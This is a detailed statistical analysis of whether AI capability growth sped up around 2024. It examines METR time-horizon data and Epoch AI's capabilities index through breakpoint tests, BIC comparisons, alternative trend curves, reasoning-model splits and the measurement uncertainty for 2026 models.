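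The post gets 3.5 months by combining a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 with one of three months for models from 2025 alone. METR's announcement has no fit for 2025 alone. It gives doubling times of 131 days (a little over four months) for models since 2023 and 89 days (about three months) for models since 2024, so the post has probably dated both windows a year too late. These doubling times correspond to growth of about sevenfold a year since 2023 and seventeenfold a year since 2024, and tenfold lies between them.

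The releases that followed METR's first paper in March 2025 are stronger evidence for the speedup. Before the revision, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had all exceeded the six-year trend, and METR's old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The revision re-estimated horizons for 14 models that already had them, and two thirds of its tasks were old. Its estimates for the newest models are more precise, which is useful, but they aren't independent evidence of fast growth.

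METR concluded more cautiously from the same numbers that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". That sensitivity affects how large the speedup is more than whether there is one. METR's two doubling times since 2024 and the two from the reconstructed lists range from 89 to 132 days, which means growth of between seven- and seventeenfold a year. Even the longest is well below the 196-day doubling time of the six-year trend.

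The long tasks could bias all of these growth estimates in the same direction. METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, and uses estimated times for the rest. According to METR's note on the method's limits, METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in these estimated times would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the estimated times are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long and the fitted line is too steep.

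Commenters on the tenfold post also noticed that since o3, the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, had grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. On the new tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 24 minutes for o3 to 42 for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling time of about 275 days. Over the same seven months, the 50% horizon rose from 121 to 320 minutes, doubling every 158 days. One commenter took this as a sign that measurement noise had inflated recent 50% horizons, and another replied that some METR staff thought the same. The post's author accepted that this could be true but wanted to see more models first.

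However, the 80% horizon isn't an independent check, because METR computes both horizons from one curve with only two parameters, position and steepness. METR warns in its note that if a model gets better at tasks it could rarely do before, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model gets no worse at easier tasks.

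## Tests for a break in the trend during 2024

Doubling times for different windows, such as 196 days since 2019 and 131 since 2023, can't show on their own that the trend changed, because the analyst chooses where each window starts. A more direct test fits one line to all the models, allows it to bend once, and estimates the date of the bend from the data. It then checks whether the bent line fits enough better than a straight one to justify its extra flexibility. Kwa and colleagues left such a test to future work, and by early 2026 several people outside METR had tried it.

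### Comparing a bent line with a straight one

The bent line has the equation

y = a + bx + c · max(0, x − τ)

where y is the log horizon, x the release date and τ the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. A straight line is the special case in which c is zero, so the best bent line always fits at least as well as the best straight one. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026), a paper about the same problem in climate records, proves the general version: splitting a trend in two can never increase the sum of squared errors, whatever the data. A closer fit is therefore no evidence of a break by itself.

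The usual remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty for every parameter:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared vertical gaps between the models and the line, and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, including the breakpoint. With 17 models, the bent line's two extra parameters add 5.7 points to its BIC, so it has to reduce RSS by at least 28% to have the lower BIC.

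Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible breakpoints. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The better fit lowered the BIC by about 9.1 points and the penalty for the added parameters raised it by 5.7, so it fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this difference to a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means that the data are 5.7 times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one.

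Searching for the best breakpoint gives the bent line an advantage, because among many candidate dates there is often one where random scatter looks like a bend. If the true trend were straight and 17 evenly spaced models scattered around it independently, a bent line with a breakpoint fixed in advance would overcome a penalty of 5.7 points by chance about 3% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that searching over the middle 80% of the dates would raise this to about one time in six, and half of those false bends would be slowdowns.

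Simulations show that other ways of detecting a break can do worse. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data without any acceleration and searched them for a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration when the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio, with no penalty for the search. This produced false alarms 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data they found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times its earlier value, just under their threshold of 2. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

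### The bent line on METR's horizons

In early 2026, a forum user applied the BIC test to METR's data, using only models that were state of the art at release, and the bent line had the lower BIC. To check that this didn't depend on a few models, the user refitted both lines a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, and concluded that the bent line clearly fits better. Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own index, redrawing the data 2,000 times, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the redraws.

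A commenter expected the date of the bend to be much less stable than the preference for a bend. The median date across the refits was 2024.31 (late April 2024). Half of the dates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 2023.00 and 2024.36.

This range is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. Each refit keeps 80% of the models, so the refits resemble one another more than fresh sets of models would. For a well-behaved estimate such as a slope, this procedure gives a spread only about half as wide as the true sampling error. That ratio may not hold for a breakpoint, which is less well behaved, but the range is still too narrow. Epoch AI used redraws as large as the original list and got a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break in its index.

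The upper percentiles also reflect one model, GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024 (2024.36 as a decimal). It was the last model before the sudden jump to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a bent line fits best if it bends at GPT-4o's release date.

The table shows the same test on METR's published horizons for its first task set. It compares the two lines for three lists of models, with the bend at GPT-4o's release. For each list, that date is either the best one or within 0.1 BIC points of the best. GPT-2's horizon is 2.4 seconds in these data.

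| Models in the fit | Number of models | Doubling time, straight line (days) | Before the bend (days) | After the bend (days) | BIC advantage of the bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original list, to February 2025 | 11 | 215 | 231 | 118 | 0.9 |
| State of the art at release, to November 2025 | 17 | 196 | 225 | 134 | 10.4 |
| The same list since 2023 | 14 | 165 | 365 | 131 | 12.8 |

When METR first suggested a speedup, the test would have favored a bent line over a straight one by only 0.9 points, a Bayes factor of about 1.5. A search for a breakpoint can easily produce an advantage that small by chance. The case for a bend comes from the models released later in 2025, which kept to the faster pace. Including them raises the advantage to 10.4 points, a Bayes factor of about 180. Removing the three models farthest from the straight line (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5) leaves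 an advantage of at least 11 points, because it also reduces the scatter around the bent line.

One commenter on the forum analysis thought BIC was an arbitrary way to test for a bend, and suggested starting from subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating them with the Bayes factor. For Epoch AI's index, a factor of 5.7 would turn those odds into only 1.4 to 1 in favour of a bend. For METR's 17 models, they would become about 45 to 1.

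The second figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because BIC treats the models' errors as independent. METR tests all models on the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit the 2025 models, their measured horizons all rise together and the trend line bends. BIC would count each model's higher horizon as separate evidence. It also does not account for the error bars on individual horizons.

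### The date of the bend and reasoning models

A second forum analysis also used only record-setting models and found the breakpoint automatically with statistical software. It placed the bend in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% horizon. It compared the lines using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of two points per parameter regardless of the number of models. BIC's penalty is 2.8 points per parameter for a list of 17 models, so AIC favours bent lines somewhat more than BIC does.

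The exact month of the break matters for explaining the speedup. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, came out in September 2024. In the first analysis, the bend seemed to come months earlier, and several models without chain-of-thought training were already on the faster trend. Its author therefore considered chain of thought an imperfect explanation, but still the most likely one. Commenters proposed reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which companies may have used before they trained models to produce long chains of thought. One pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering when it came out in June 2024.

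METR's horizons don't date the bend precisely enough to decide between these explanations. In the list of 17 models, moving the bend from GPT-4o's release to o1-preview's worsens the BIC by only about 2 points, and moving it to late October worsens it by about 3. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's data to October 2024, half a year later than both forum analyses do, and finds growth 40% faster afterwards.

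At a commenter's suggestion, the first author also replaced the single breakpoint with separate lines for models with chain-of-thought training and for the rest. This version included models that weren't state of the art at release. The author took the result as good evidence that chain of thought caused the change, but acknowledged that companies may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later compared how well different curves predict new releases and also found that separate lines for reasoning and other models did best.

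However, all the chain-of-thought models were released in or after September 2024, so anything else that improved models from that autumn onwards would also separate the two groups. Including weaker models adds to the difficulty, because a small or cheap model released in 2025 can lower one of the lines even though it is not evidence about the frontier.

### A sudden bend or a gradual curve

A test that compares only a bent line with a straight one can also suggest a break when the trend is a smooth curve. The temperature paper proves that if the true trend curves smoothly upwards, for example as a quadratic, a test for a break will almost certainly reject the straight line once there are enough data, even though the trend has no breakpoint. Growth that had sped up a little every year since 2019 would therefore give the same test result as a break in 2024.

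On METR's 17 models, a quadratic fits about as well as the bent line. It needs only three parameters, and its BIC is 0.7 points lower. If GPT-2's horizon is rounded from 2.4 seconds to 2, the bent line's BIC is 0.6 points lower than the quadratic's. The quadratic's doubling time falls from about a year in early 2019 to 190 days at the start of 2023 and 140 days by November 2025. The second forum analysis included a quadratic and found that it fitted much better than the straight line but not as well as the bent one.

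If the trend bent once, the doubling time should now stay at about 130 days until something else changes, but if the trend is quadratic, the doubling time should keep getting shorter.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a Bayesian method to compare more trend shapes. Moss combined METR's two calculations in one statistical model, like those used to score exams, that gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. The model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss tried four curves for how ability grows with release date: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve that levels off.

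All four fitted TH1.1 about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points, and their errors in predicted success rates were nearly identical. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which agrees with METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The forecasts differed much more. On average, the straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027.

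This is not evidence against a break in 2024, because Moss did not fit a line whose slope could change, and the data on the new task set start too late to test for a break properly. The first model is GPT-4, from March 2023, and the average release date in the analysis is September 2024, after the supposed break.

If every model in the window came out after τ, the term max(0, x − τ) in the equation of the bent line equals x − τ, which is a straight line. The fit then can't separate b from c, because a change in one can offset any change in the other. With a few models before τ, the fit can separate them, but only poorly. The precision depends on how far max(0, x − τ) departs from a straight line over the dates in the window. The sum of its squared departures is a fifth as large for the list since 2023 as for the list since 2019, so with the same scatter the standard error of the change in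 slope is about twice as large.

The bent line has an even larger advantage on the list since 2023, shown in the last row of the table. This does not contradict the point above, because that list's doubling time of 365 days before the bend comes almost entirely from the two GPT-4 versions and GPT-4o, and so describes a slow year between spring 2023 and spring 2024. The list since 2019 has a doubling time of 225 days before the bend. Growth after the bend was 1.7 times as fast as before it on the list since 2019 and 2.8 times as fast on the list since 2023, but only the first figure compares the recent pace with the six-year trend.

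In a reply to Moss, a METR researcher raised the missing years and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period from 2019. Moss then combined the old and new horizons. The scores still differed by only about 3 points, but adding the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that the smooth curves fit poorly. Moss saw little reason to go back so far, partly because the well-known kink falls roughly where the new data begin. Excluding the earlier data is reasonable for forecasting, but those data are needed to establish whether the kink is real.

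Korenblit, a data science student, later extended Moss's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and did fit a bent line. Its slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at a break in early 2024. A weighted average of the bent and straight lines predicted best with 64% of the weight on the bent line and 36% on the straight one. Korenblit noted that the two lines fit almost equally well and called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

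The slope rises nearly eightfold, far more than in the other analyses, probably because the two GPT-4 versions of 2023 have almost the same horizon on the new tasks. Korenblit found weaker support for the bend because his method allowed for uncertainty about the tasks and their lengths, whereas BIC applied to a list of horizons treats each one as exact.

The trend may also have bent more than once. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, then improved rapidly, then returned to their earlier slope after o3. A test with a single breakpoint can't detect that pattern. The 50% horizons on the first task set also grew slowly and then rapidly, but they didn't return to the earlier pace after o3. They doubled every 137 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5.

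### Did the models cross an easy part of the scale?

The bend could also come from a flat range in task difficulty: between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this range in October 2026 when they used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate a single curve relating a task's human time to its difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and this assumption is close to the estimated curve outside the flat range.

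Because of the flat range, an AI with a 15-minute horizon succeeds only slightly more often than one with a 4-minute horizon, on both short and long tasks. To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. The curve did better than the straight conversion on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, though for most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

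On METR's first task set, the best models were inside this flat range from March 2023 to October 2024, and the supposed break falls in that period. Crossing the range might explain why horizons grew faster in 2024, but Nguyen and Fithian's paper doesn't discuss that speedup.

The timing does not fit well with the inference that the flat range made growth look fast. Growth should then have looked fast from the time GPT-4 entered the range, but the best horizon rose only from 5.4 to 9.2 minutes in the 14 months up to GPT-4o, a doubling time of about 560 days. Growth should also have slowed once models left the range, but the horizon doubled every 123 days from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The flat range might account for part of the burst between May and December 2024, but not for the fast growth that followed.

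Another result in the same paper weakens the inference further. Besides horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the paper's own corrected horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian say the scores match so well because METR fits each model's curve to its results across all tasks, most of which lie outside the flat range, so assuming a steady rise in difficulty has little effect on the ranking or spacing of the models. If METR's plot is in effect a plot of ability, a bend in it also indicates a change in how fast ability grew.

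The flat range matters more for the size of the bend. The slope just before the break depends on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose horizons are sensitive to the choice of curve. Raising or lowering those horizons would change the apparent speedup even if the horizons of models released after May 2024 stayed the same.

It is also unclear whether the flat range exists outside METR's tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Its estimated horizons double about every six months. Moss also saw little curvature on METR's own tasks, but had assumed a linear relationship and only checked the deviations from it. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape directly.

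Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability and capabilities generally* that the acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons might be a shared artefact, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. If so, the agreement between the two measures on 2024 is weaker confirmation of a break than it seems. The flat range between 2 and 30 minutes can't be that shared artefact, however, because Epoch AI's index doesn't use human completion times.

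## Epoch AI's comparison of four ways to choose the data points

Most tests of whether the trend changed in 2024 used only models that were state of the art at release. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI checked whether the result depends on this way of selecting models. It prepared the data in four ways, fitted eight curves to each version and compared how well the curves predicted later models.

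### Weighting by release and weighting by day

Two of the four methods use one data point per model. "State of the art at release" is the strict frontier rule. "Named releases" includes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record, but leaves out minor variants.

The other two methods use one data point per calendar day. "Daily maximum" gives each day the score of the best model released so far, so its plot looks like a staircase. "Daily interpolation" connects consecutive records with sloping lines instead of steps.

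The choice of data points matters because companies often release several versions of a model. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points in October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record by almost 3 points. A fit with one data point per record gives both releases the same weight.

In an invented example, five models come out 180 days apart, with time horizons of 10, 20, 40, 44 and 160 minutes. The fourth falls below the doubling trend of the other four. Over the 15 days after its release, its developer releases five variants, each about 1% better than the last, ending at 46 minutes. Each variant sets a new record, so the strict rule includes all five.

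| Data points in the fit | Doubling time without the variants (days) | Doubling time with the variants (days) |
|---|---|---|
| One per record-setting release | 197 | 228 |
| Daily maximum | 258 | 252 |
| Daily interpolation | 215 | 218 |

With one point per release, the variants lengthen the doubling time by 31 days, because six of the ten points come from the same two weeks and all six are below the line. The daily versions hardly change, because 15 days are only 2% of the period. Leaving out minor variants, as the named-releases rule does, would also prevent this distortion.

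Release frequency also affects the daily maximum, but in a different way. The daily maximum stays flat between releases, so it falls further behind the underlying trend when the gaps are longer. Suppose that horizons double every 183 days for three years. If companies release one model a year, the daily maximum gives a doubling time of about 205 days. If they switch to one every two months in the third year, it gives about 165 days. Epoch AI included daily interpolation to avoid this effect, and that method gives 183 days in both cases.

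### The four preparations on METR's horizons

Epoch AI says its high-level conclusions hold for all four ways of choosing the data points. It presents these conclusions as a ranking of curves, not as doubling times. The next table gives doubling times calculated from METR's published horizons on the larger task set, up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Epoch AI doesn't list its named releases, so the second row uses a plausible selection: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

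| Preparation | Doubling time since 2023 (days) | Doubling time since 2024 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art at release | 130 | 96 |
| Named releases | 128 | 100 |
| Daily maximum | 135 | 97 |
| Daily interpolation | 127 | 97 |

For a given starting year, the method of choosing data points changes the doubling time by at most 8 days. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it by 28 to 38 days. Minor model variants therefore don't explain the fast growth on METR's measure. METR tests few of them, so its list of records never included as many as the list in the invented example.

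The daily versions have many more data points but no more information, because the 987 daily values since March 2023 all come from 11 measured horizons. Almost any pattern will appear significant under a formula that treats the days as independent. For example, for a bent line to have a better BIC than a straight one, the bend must reduce the squared errors by about 35% with 11 models, but only by 1.4% with 987 daily values.

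### Choosing a curve by its forecasts

Besides METR's horizons, Epoch AI used three indices: its own Epoch Capabilities Index, one for mathematics built from several sets of problems, and one based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For the last two, it estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

The simplest of the eight curves is a single straight line. Another has two independent lines, one for reasoning models (those with chain-of-thought training) and one for all other models. A third is a line with at most one bend. The remaining five speed up smoothly: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. METR's horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so an exponential curve there means the growth rate grows exponentially. The hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

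Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. It had chosen in advance to use the average error over the following six months as its main score. Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve that follows random scatter will usually forecast badly.

For METR's measure, the first round of forecasts uses data up to January 2024 and so depends on very few models. Epoch AI chose the starting points to give each curve at least four or five data points. On the larger task set, METR has only two models from before January 2024, the GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023. The first round therefore probably also includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with their horizons from the old task set.

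Epoch AI also checked whether removing one model would change which curve forecasts best. For the daily versions, it instead removed a continuous block covering 10% of the data. A curve counts as one of the best if it beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so with 20 models or fewer, one such trial is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

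Unlike the leave-one-out tests on the doubling time, this check shows whether the same type of curve keeps ranking first, not how much its slope changes. A straight line could rank first in every trial while its doubling time varied between 100 and 150 days.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

Three of the four measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines did best across these three. According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

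METR's published horizons give a similar result. For the five record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the doubling time is 240 days. For the six reasoning models from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5, it is 105 days, so their horizons grew 2.3 times as fast. At o1-preview's release date, the line fitted to the reasoning models gives a horizon 1.7 times as long as the other line does.

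The ratio of 2.3 depends on how individual models are classified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without a long chain of thought. If it counts as a non-reasoning model, that group's doubling time falls to 177 days and the ratio to 1.7. If the list is instead split by date at o1-preview's release, only the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves to the later group, and the ratio rises to 3.3. Moving a single model can therefore put the ratio below or above the range of "two to three times".

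Like the forum analysis of chain-of-thought models, this split can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in autumn 2024. Over the same few months, companies also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer. On Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale, too, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split is "not a perfectly clean dichotomy".

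The forecasting test also gives the separate lines an advantage that a real forecaster would not have had, because predicting a later model's score requires knowing which line it belongs on. In the summer of 2024, nobody outside the companies could have known that the next record-setting models would be reasoning models, or how fast they would improve. A new line needs at least two points, and METR's list had no second reasoning model until o1 in December 2024. The good result for separate lines is evidence that they describe the data well, but not that anyone could have used them to predict the speedup.

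### How much the slower line depends on GPT-4

In a follow-up with data from September 2026, Epoch AI again fitted separate lines to its index for reasoning models and other models. Each line uses only the models that set a record within their own group, 13 with reasoning and 10 without. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6.

For this analysis, Epoch AI simplified the classification by counting every model released up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The reasoning group therefore includes some later models without a chain of thought, such as GPT-4.1, but these don't affect the line because none of them set a record.

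The choice of the first model matters much more. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning line with the March 2023 GPT-4, which it considers the first frontier model in the dataset. Refitting the line to the published scores without that model raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models then improved only 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times. Removing o1-mini, the first model on the reasoning line, lowers that line's slope only from 14.2 to 13.9 points a year.

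GPT-4 has so much influence because almost a year passed before the next record, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. From February 2024 on, non-reasoning models improved at nearly 11 points a year. Much of the contrast between the two lines therefore comes from the slow year after GPT-4. Growth had already picked up before o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September 2024, which agrees with the earlier tests that put the change in growth rate in spring 2024. This again suggests that reasoning doesn't fully explain the faster growth.

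GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were 120.8, the slope of the non-reasoning line would be 8.8 points a year. The speedup in the earlier breakpoint analysis was similarly uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the models, growth after the break was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as before.

The line for reasoning models predicted at least one later release well. It reaches 165.8 points in mid-September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. However, the 90% prediction interval for that date runs from about 162 to 171, so a fairly different trend would also have been consistent with that score.

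*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses a similar division to argue that growth may slow. The paper splits progress on METR's measure into base and reasoning components, each following an S-shaped curve. Growth in the base component peaks just after o1-preview's release, and the paper projected that growth in the reasoning component would soon peak too. Continued fast growth would then require another breakthrough of similar size.

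Epoch AI's six-month scores can't settle this disagreement, because the projections from the S-shaped curve and METR's exponential trend don't diverge much until about July 2026, after Epoch AI's April report. Because there are so few AI models, the paper also judges its curves by how closely they fit the existing data, which is weak evidence about whether growth will level off.

### WeirdML and the other measures

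WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But it notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably.

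WeirdML showed no acceleration, but its time horizons grew almost as fast as METR's. The benchmark's developer converted its results to time horizons and found a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days) for models from June 2023 to February 2026, compared with METR's 131 days for the period since 2023. The developer saw no bend in 2024 but had only a couple of models from before then. The absolute horizons are very uncertain because language models estimated how long people would need for the tasks. The developer's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times shorter, and adjusting for them lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

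The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be, because the measures cover many of the same models and their subjects overlap. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that progress on hard mathematics drives much of Epoch AI's index, so the index and the mathematics measure may partly reflect the same gains.

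Epoch AI points out that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers, and companies have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks, so the acceleration "may not be as general as the headline numbers suggest". Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks from other fields, but few of them cover enough models from both before and after 2024.

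## The newest models of 2026 and their pull on the slope

The record-setting models of 2026 are at the end of every window, where leverage is high, and METR can measure their horizons least well. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so METR has to estimate the newest models' horizons from the few tasks that take a working day or more. Together, high leverage and poor measurement could distort the slope badly. The size of the effect depends on the window, and for windows that start in 2023 or 2024 it is smaller than one would expect from the error bars.

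### Three values for Claude Opus 4.6

METR first published a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. The March correction to the curve-fitting lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR then excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Excluding them changed most other models' horizons by only 5–10%.

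The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks about optimising machine-learning programs. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Claude Opus 4.6 does well on optimisation problems generally. The drop therefore shows that a handful of tasks can change a horizon at the top of the range by 40%, not that the higher figure needed correcting.

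The published interval is wider still, from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, a forecaster who joined METR in early 2026, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly because the human times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured.

The next table adds Claude Opus 4.6 to the models that had set a record on TH1.1 by the end of 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changes from row to row.

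| Horizon used for Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since 2023 (days) | Since 2024 (days) | Since 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model left out | 128 | 102 | 130 |
| 14 h 30 min (first published) | 122 | 99 | 112 |
| 11 h 59 min (corrected) | 124 | 101 | 117 |
| 7 h 11 min (private tasks only) | 127 | 105 | 134 |
| 5.3 h (lower end of the interval) | 129 | 108 | 146 |
| 66 h (upper end of the interval) | 113 | 89 | 83 |

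Halving the horizon from 14.5 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes lengthens the doubling time by only 5 days when the trend is fitted from 2023 and by 6 days when fitted from 2024, but by 22 days when fitted from 2025.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest model, but it has limited influence on the slope because other records are so close to it in date. Four models set records within 79 days, from Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November to Claude Opus 4.6, and together they determine the upper end of the fitted line. In the window since 2023, Claude Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the March 2023 GPT-4, which has no other records near it in date. The oldest model also has more leverage than the newest in the windows since 2024 and since 2025.

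The doubling time since 2023 stays between 113 and 129 days even at the ends of the interval. At 5.3 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would not have beaten GPT-5.2's 6 hours 34 minutes, so the strict frontier rule would have removed it, which gives the 128 days in the first row. With the corrected horizon, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by 23 days, more than the whole range of results from the interval in either window.

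### A horizon with only a lower limit

METR reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, and considers its measurements unreliable above that length. An ordinary least-squares fit requires a single number for each model, so it can't use this result as reported. An analyst can leave the model out, enter it as exactly 16 hours, or use a method for censored data, which treats 16 hours as a lower bound.

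Leaving the model out biases the estimated growth downwards, because it discards a result for being too high to measure. Plotting the model at 16 hours also makes growth look too slow if its true horizon is longer. The next table compares these choices with plotting it at two longer horizons. It uses an early April 2026 date for the model and the corrected value for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Horizon used for Claude Mythos Preview | Doubling time since 2023 (days) | Since 2024 (days) | Since 2025 (days) |
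|---|---|---|---|
| Model left out | 124 | 101 | 117 |
| 16 h | 121 | 100 | 112 |
| 32 h | 117 | 96 | 98 |
| 64 h | 113 | 91 | 87 |

If its horizon is 16 hours, the model is close to the existing trend and has little effect on the fitted doubling time. Each further doubling of its horizon shortens the doubling time by 4 or 5 days in the two longer windows and by 11 to 14 days in the window since 2025. Any claim based on this model that growth sped up again in 2026 therefore depends on how far its horizon was above 16 hours, which TH1.1 can't measure.

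### Weaker models released after the record-setters

METR also measured four models in the first half of 2026 that set no record. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 6 hours 30 minutes, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5 hours 50 minutes, GPT-5.4 5 hours 42 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol 11 hours 18 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, more than four months after Claude Opus 4.6, and had a slightly shorter horizon.

The strict frontier rule excludes all four. Including every model with a horizon on TH1.1 expands the list since 2023 from 15 models to 24, with Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours in both. The doubling time hardly changes, from 121 to 120 days, because the extra models include weak releases from both early 2024 and 2026, which lower the line at both ends. A window that starts in 2025 excludes the weak models of early 2024, so including every model lengthens the doubling time from 112 to 133 days. For the window since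 2024, the change is between these two, with the doubling time rising from 100 to 106 days.

Anthropic's models set both of the records that METR measured on TH1.1 in 2026. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every 91 days. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, they doubled about every 194 days. Each figure depends on only two models, so the difference may partly be noise. A line through the records describes the best available model, which in these months came from Anthropic. Other companies' models could have improved at a quite different pace.

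### Shared errors and errors in the newest models

Whether a measurement error changes the slope depends on which models it affects. If the log horizon of model i is wrong by cᵢ, the slope is wrong by

Δb = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)cᵢ / Sₓₓ

An error shared equally by every model cancels out of the fitted slope, because the models' signed distances from the average release date add up to zero. But an error in only the newest models changes the slope, because their distances are all positive and can't cancel.

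The March correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 17%. Lowering every horizon by 17% would have left the doubling time since 2023 at 122 days, but lowering only that of Claude Opus 4.6 raises it to 124 days. If the horizons of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also fell by 17%, it would be 128 days. METR found smaller changes for earlier models, so the fully corrected doubling time is probably between 124 and 128 days.

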